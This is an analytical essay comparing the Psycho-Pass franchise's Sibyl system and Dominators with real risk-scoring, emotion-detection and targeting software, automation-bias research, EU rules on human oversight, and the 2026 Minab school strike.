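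In episode 20, Sibyl reveals its nature to Tsunemori and asks for her help. She accepts that society needs the system but not that the system is just. According to the Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Place Where Justice Is Found*, she then offers to capture Makishima alive if Sibyl withdraws the order to kill Kogami. Sibyl agrees. In the next episode she also gets the exception that lets her stun anyone, so that she can stop either man without killing him.

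Akane Tsunemori gets more out of Sibyl than any other officer in the first season, but she has to negotiate for it because her rank gives her no right to any of it. Sibyl agrees because she can deliver something it wants. An Inspector with nothing to offer could not have had the execution order withdrawn, however unjust it was.

The plan fails in the final episode. Tsunemori finds Kogami, takes his revolver and hands him her Dominator, warning him that she will shoot him in the leg if he tries to kill Makishima. When Makishima escapes in a truck, she clings to the back and shoots out a tyre. The crash injures them both. Kogami recovers the revolver, reloads it, follows Makishima into a field and shoots him in the head.

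The police never find a lawful way to deal with Makishima or correct Sibyl's mistake about him. The Dominators will not fire at him, and after his arrest Sibyl offers him a place in the system. Kogami can stop him for good only by leaving the police and murdering him with a home-made gun.

### Shindo refuses an order

The 2020 film *Psycho-Pass 3: First Inspector*, which Tow Ubukata wrote, contains a more direct refusal. Inspector Arata Shindo has captured Koichi Azusawa, who led an armed attack on the Bureau's headquarters. Sibyl bypasses its own rules and orders Shindo to kill him. Azusawa, who worships Sibyl, asks Shindo to obey. Shindo refuses, saying that nobody may take away a person's right to atone. Sibyl accepts his refusal and lets him arrest Azusawa.

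Siddiqui takes this scene, together with the hostage rescue, as evidence that "a sliver of autonomy" survives under Sibyl. Officers can choose whether to shoot, and inventive ones can find less violent ways to use the weapon. Nakamura instead emphasizes that "The Dominator, not the user, decides the operation mode" and that the police are not fully in charge of the violence they carry out. The two accounts are compatible, because Nakamura describes who sets the severity and Siddiqui describes who fires, but they differ over how much the officer's remaining choice is worth.

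A refusal that succeeds only because Sibyl accepts it looks more like permission than control. If Sibyl had insisted, Shindo could still have kept his finger off the trigger, and to that extent he had control. But Sibyl could have sent another officer or, if it still had a body like Kasei's, killed Azusawa itself, so his survival depended on Sibyl's consent.

By the same test, Tsunemori has more control in the hostage scene, although her rebellion there is much smaller. She stuns Kogami without permission, before anyone can object, and by the time Ginoza arrives, Shimazu's score has fallen and the lethal verdict no longer applies. She has changed the result as well as avoiding killing Shimazu herself. Her shot in episode 18 is similar. An officer's control over a Dominator seems to be greatest in the few seconds before Sibyl or a superior can respond.

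Siddiqui's examples are also limited as evidence about officers in general, because Shindo is criminally asymptomatic and Tsunemori has an unusually stable mind. Neither has much reason to fear that defying Sibyl will ruin their score. If the freedom to refuse belongs mainly to people like them, most of the police don't have it.

Filippo Cervelli's *Mindless happiness* offers a bleaker view, which Siddiqui adopts for the general population. Citizens willingly let the machine think for them in return for a happy and stable life. They live in what Cervelli calls "mindless presentism", an endless present in which the same problems recur and nobody looks for a lasting solution. This describes the public well, and it fits Ginoza when he agrees to redo his report, but not Tsunemori, who thinks about Sibyl constantly and reaches a conclusion she dislikes.

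### "People protect the law"

In the final episode, while Akane and Kogami are hunting Makishima, she responds to the claim in Kogami's letter that the law can't protect people. She tells him, "The law doesn't protect people. People protect the law." She defines law as the accumulated feelings of people who have hated evil and looked for a decent way to live, not as rules or institutions. Those feelings are fragile compared with anger and hatred, so people have to keep defending them, according to the speech as given in the Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Perfect World*. SF Encyclopedia notes that Sibyl believes the reverse, that the law protects the people.

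This idea lets her separate the law from Sibyl. She can oppose Kogami's revenge out of respect for the law and still despise the system that administers it. She later tells Sibyl that nothing demeans the law more than creating one that isn't worth protecting. In the speech, Siddiqui finds an alternative to Sibyl where people actively keep the law alive instead of having a system impose it on them for their own good. Siddiqui also notes the irony that Sibyl's law already runs on people's feelings, in the form of scores.

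Tsunemori gives the public no chance to do what she says people must do, because she helps to keep Sibyl's nature secret and citizens can neither defend nor reject a system when they don't know what it is. Her reason is practical, and Nakamura quotes her as conceding that "the current society cannot hold without Sibyl". She has some evidence for this. When criminals in the helmets began committing crimes openly, members of the public took bloody revenge and riots broke out. But this happened in a country that had relied on Sibyl for decades and had let its other means of keeping order weaken. The riots show how dependent people have become, which is a reason to replace Sibyl slowly but not necessarily to keep it.

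Sibyl tells Tsunemori that it would like to reveal itself one day to citizens who would accept its rule anyway, and that watching her oppose it will help it learn how to win them over. Siddiqui compares Sibyl's habit of adapting to its critics with recuperation, the process by which powerful institutions survive by absorbing their opponents' ideas. On that view, Tsunemori's dissent may strengthen the system. She still tells Sibyl, "One day, someone will come to this room to turn off the power," but she leaves the room with the power on. Two months later she is at a crime scene, advising a new Inspector to be wary of the Enforcers but to trust them.

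## How the fiction compares with real human review

Several scholars compare Sibyl with software that police and courts already use. The criminologist Mark Wood, in *Algorithmic Tyranny* (2019), reads the series as depicting a society where algorithms do most of the classifying and crime has become a type of data. Siddiqui builds on Wood by separating the actual person from the "datafied" one. The actual person bears the consequences of Sibyl's judgment of the data.

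Siddiqui applies this to predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. Police records show whom officers arrested, not everyone who broke the law. A forecast built on these records can send officers back to the same people, and the new arrests then seem to confirm the forecast. Okura's loop differs slightly because, by his account, the label changed his own behaviour rather than that of the police.

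### Risk scores in courts and on patrol maps

*Is Justice Just Data?* (Lee, 2025) compares Sibyl with two American tools. One is PredPol, which used historical crime data to forecast the time and place of future offences. Lee relies on a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who simulated its use on drug crime in Oakland, California. They found that it would have directed police at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The simulation shows what the software would do with such records, not what Oakland's police did.

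The other tool is COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Lee cites a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which found that COMPAS was correct about 61% of the time. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true if the groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, so the argument is partly about which kind of fairness matters more.

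The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on COMPAS in the case of Eric Loomis, whom police arrested in 2013 in a car used in a shooting. The sentencing judge considered his COMPAS score and gave him six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a formula its owner kept secret. In 2016 the court upheld the sentence but limited the use of COMPAS. Judges must receive written warnings about the tool's weaknesses, must not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence.

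Lee calls the ruling contradictory because the court allowed the tool while admitting that it was opaque and possibly biased. The criticism is fair from Loomis's side, since warning the judge did not help Loomis test the formula. But Lee goes too far in likening the ruling to Sibyl's logic, because a Wisconsin judge has to justify the sentence on grounds other than the score, which is all an Inspector has.

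The comparisons also fail in more basic ways. PredPol scored places, and COMPAS scores people the police have already arrested. Neither fires a weapon, and a defendant with a high COMPAS score still has a lawyer, a hearing and an appeal. The franchise's closest match to PredPol is the "Conflict Coefficient", which rates whole communities and was a late addition, in the 2023 film *Psycho-Pass: Providence*.

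Sibyl and COMPAS also differ in accuracy. In the first season, Sibyl mostly measures stress correctly, and the open question is what stress proves about a person. COMPAS gets about four predictions in ten wrong, so its users face a more basic problem than Tsunemori does, which is whether the prediction is correct.

### Vibraimage

Vibraimage, a Russian product sold in Japan, comes closer to Sibyl's scan. It films a person's head, measures tiny involuntary movements and converts them into scores for aggression, stress, tension and other states. Its inventor, Viktor Minkin, argues that these movements reveal emotion because the organs of balance are closely tied to it.

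Wright (2020), in *Suspect AI*, describes being tested at the Japanese distributor's office in Tokyo. Wright scored 52.4 for aggression, just above the normal range of 20 to 50, and a director said Wright was potentially "a very aggressive person" without knowing it. The report also included a colour-coded "aura" laid over a picture of Wright's face, a close real-world counterpart to the Hue. As with the Crime Coefficient, the subject's own account doesn't count, because the distributor promotes the software as detecting what people don't know about themselves.

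According to the distributor's managers, the electronics company NEC used the system to vet staff at nuclear power stations, and the security firm ALSOK used it to look for suspicious people at the 2016 G7 summit. Rex's *Rental of the suspicious person pre-detection system 'DEFENDER-X'* advertises the security version as a way to detect people who may commit crimes.

The evidence that Vibraimage works is very thin. Wright found that people with a commercial interest had written much of the research. Minkin's own paper on accuracy compared versions of the same software with one another, which can show that they agree but not that any of them is right. In 2018 Ōkubo and colleagues, a Japanese team with no apparent commercial link, compared Vibraimage scores with established psychological tests and found almost no significant correlations. They concluded that nobody could tell what the scores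 measured. For that reason they couldn't rule out its use for finding suspects, but their conclusion gives police no reason to buy it.

In a newer study, *Comparative study of an ai-based visual psychophysiological analysis platform and self-report scales*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) tested a related tool from a different company on depression instead of crime. They examined 98 outpatients at a hospital in Shenzhen, China. Psychiatrists judged 73 of them to be at high risk of depression, and the tool flagged 70 of those. The paper presents this sensitivity of 95.9% as the tool's great strength.

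But the tool also flagged 24 of the 25 patients who were not at high risk. About 74% of all the patients were at high risk, as were about 74% of those it flagged, so doctors learned nothing new from a flag. The tool's developer is one of the listed affiliations, which if anything makes the poor result more believable. A police scanner that performed like this would flag nearly everyone it scanned.

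### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. Ginoza seems to be responding to a false alarm when he stuns Shimazu. Tsunemori's failure to stop Makishima is not automation bias, because she doesn't believe the gun's reading.

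For their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six trials in which software compared passing faces with a watchlist and officers reviewed the matches. The researchers could assess 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the remaining 22 people, and the software had misidentified 14 of them.

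The officers caught many of the software's errors but acted on many others. Fussey and Murray thought officers tended to presume they should intervene once the software produced a match. The sample is small and the software has improved since, but these were working police on real streets. They could also correct a mistake by checking the person's identity, whereas a lethal shot from a Dominator can't be undone.

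Judges did better in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 1,900 bail cases. The judge saw a risk score in a randomly chosen set of these cases. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and relying on the algorithm alone would have made them worse. The judge evidently added something the score lacked, though one county's bail hearings may not represent other courts, let alone a police operation.

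In a survey experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the military task of identifying aircraft, then offered them advice from a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the numbers may not apply to soldiers, but the pattern suggests that a short training course could make overreliance worse.

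Together, the studies support neither the idea that people always obey machines nor the idea that a human check reliably catches errors. Much seems to depend on whether the reviewer has information that the machine lacks. Officers in *Psycho-Pass* often do, as Tsunemori does about Shimazu.

### What European law requires of the human

Lee presents the European Union as the place with safeguards against a system like Sibyl. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. If a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

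A separate 2016 EU directive, not the GDPR, covers police work against crime. Its Article 11 forbids purely automated decisions that seriously harm someone, unless a law authorizes them and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

The Dominator might still fall under both rules, which cover "solely" automated decisions, even though an officer pulls the trigger. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, Sibyl would be making the decision when it calculated the Crime Coefficient.

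Lee also writes that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classes predictive policing and social scoring as "high-risk", meaning lawful under strict conditions, but Article 5 of the Act bans harmful forms of social scoring. Article 5(1)(d) also bans AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. This second ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

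Lee is right about part of the field, since the Act's high-risk list includes tools that assess a person's risk of offending without relying solely on profiling. Forecasts about places, like PredPol's, generally fall outside the ban because they don't assess individuals.

The Crime Coefficient would almost certainly be illegal under this rule. Sibyl scores Shimazu from her mental state, without any facts linking her to a crime. Oryo's case is closer to the exemption, but the gun does not support Kogami's assessment of the evidence against her.

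Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should stay aware of. A Dominator would fail most of these requirements, since an officer can disregard the verdict but can't interpret or reverse it. Article 14 does not address the consequences an overseer faces for refusing, which were one of the conditions for real control over a shot. The nearest provision is in Article 26, which requires organizations using such systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

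The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Under the Act as adopted, Article 14 was to apply to high-risk police systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as December 2027. In December 2026 the ban is therefore the firmer protection. The Act exempts military systems, so neither protection applies to their use in war.

### Maven and the school at Minab

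Palantir's Maven Smart System analyses satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence to identify possible targets for the US military. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. That averages one target about every 86 seconds, but commanders may have approved many of them before the war began, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each.

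On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

The cause is still disputed. Torpey cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's technology. Earlier reports had pointed to outdated targeting data. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each failure contributed.

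Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

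Even if Amodei is right about the final decision, it is unclear what the person making it knew and whether they had time to check. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. If the reports of old data are correct, the people who gave approval did not catch the error.

The Minab strike bears on how much protection a required human decision gives when the information is bad and the pace is high. Its resemblance to *Psycho-Pass* is otherwise limited. Nobody has reported that software condemned the children for their state of mind. A Dominator's user also stands in front of the target with a fresh reading, while the people who approve a missile strike may be relying on old pictures of a building.

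Evidence on Maven's wider record is also limited. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths does not prove that Maven was the cause, since a military that strikes more targets will probably kill more civilians even if its accuracy stays the same. Palantir now emphasizes civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

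The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that, after grave civilian harm, the Pentagon should have to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. This check would not depend on one person spotting an error in time, though it would come too late for the first victims.

### The case for restraining the officer

Human police make mistakes too, and some officers treat people differently because of race or class. According to The Society Pages, advocates of automated justice expect algorithms to reduce human bias and make outcomes more consistent.

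Some research supports them. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York City records to simulate bail decisions by an algorithm. They estimated that it could cut the number of people in jail before trial by up to 42% without any increase in crime. This is in tension with the Dane County result, but the Wisconsin tool was a simple scoring scheme and the New York algorithm was a more powerful statistical model. The New York result also comes from a simulation, whereas the Wisconsin researchers tested a score that a working judge saw.

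In 1972 New York's police department adopted stricter rules on when officers could shoot. James Fyfe (1979), in *Administrative Interventions on Police Shooting Discretion*, found that shootings by officers then fell by about 30%. This is good evidence for the principle behind the Dominator's lock, that officers with less discretion may kill fewer people. It is also evidence that police can get some of that benefit without an algorithm, from a written rule that everyone can read and a court can apply.

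Much in *Psycho-Pass* supports the case for automation, beginning with the trigger lock. SF Encyclopedia describes the Japan of the series as stable and prosperous, and Siddiqui notes that Sibyl arose from a need for stability while the world outside was at war. Hourigan hesitates to call the setting a traditional dystopia because people under Sibyl have many ordinary consumer freedoms.

The series concedes much less on bias. Mediamatic's essay on the series calls Sibyl's supposed freedom from human bias a fiction, and the revelation of what Sibyl is made of supports this. A character in the first episode defends the system by saying it does not "discriminate". This is true in a narrow sense, because Sibyl applies the same thresholds to Shimazu as to the man who kidnapped her.
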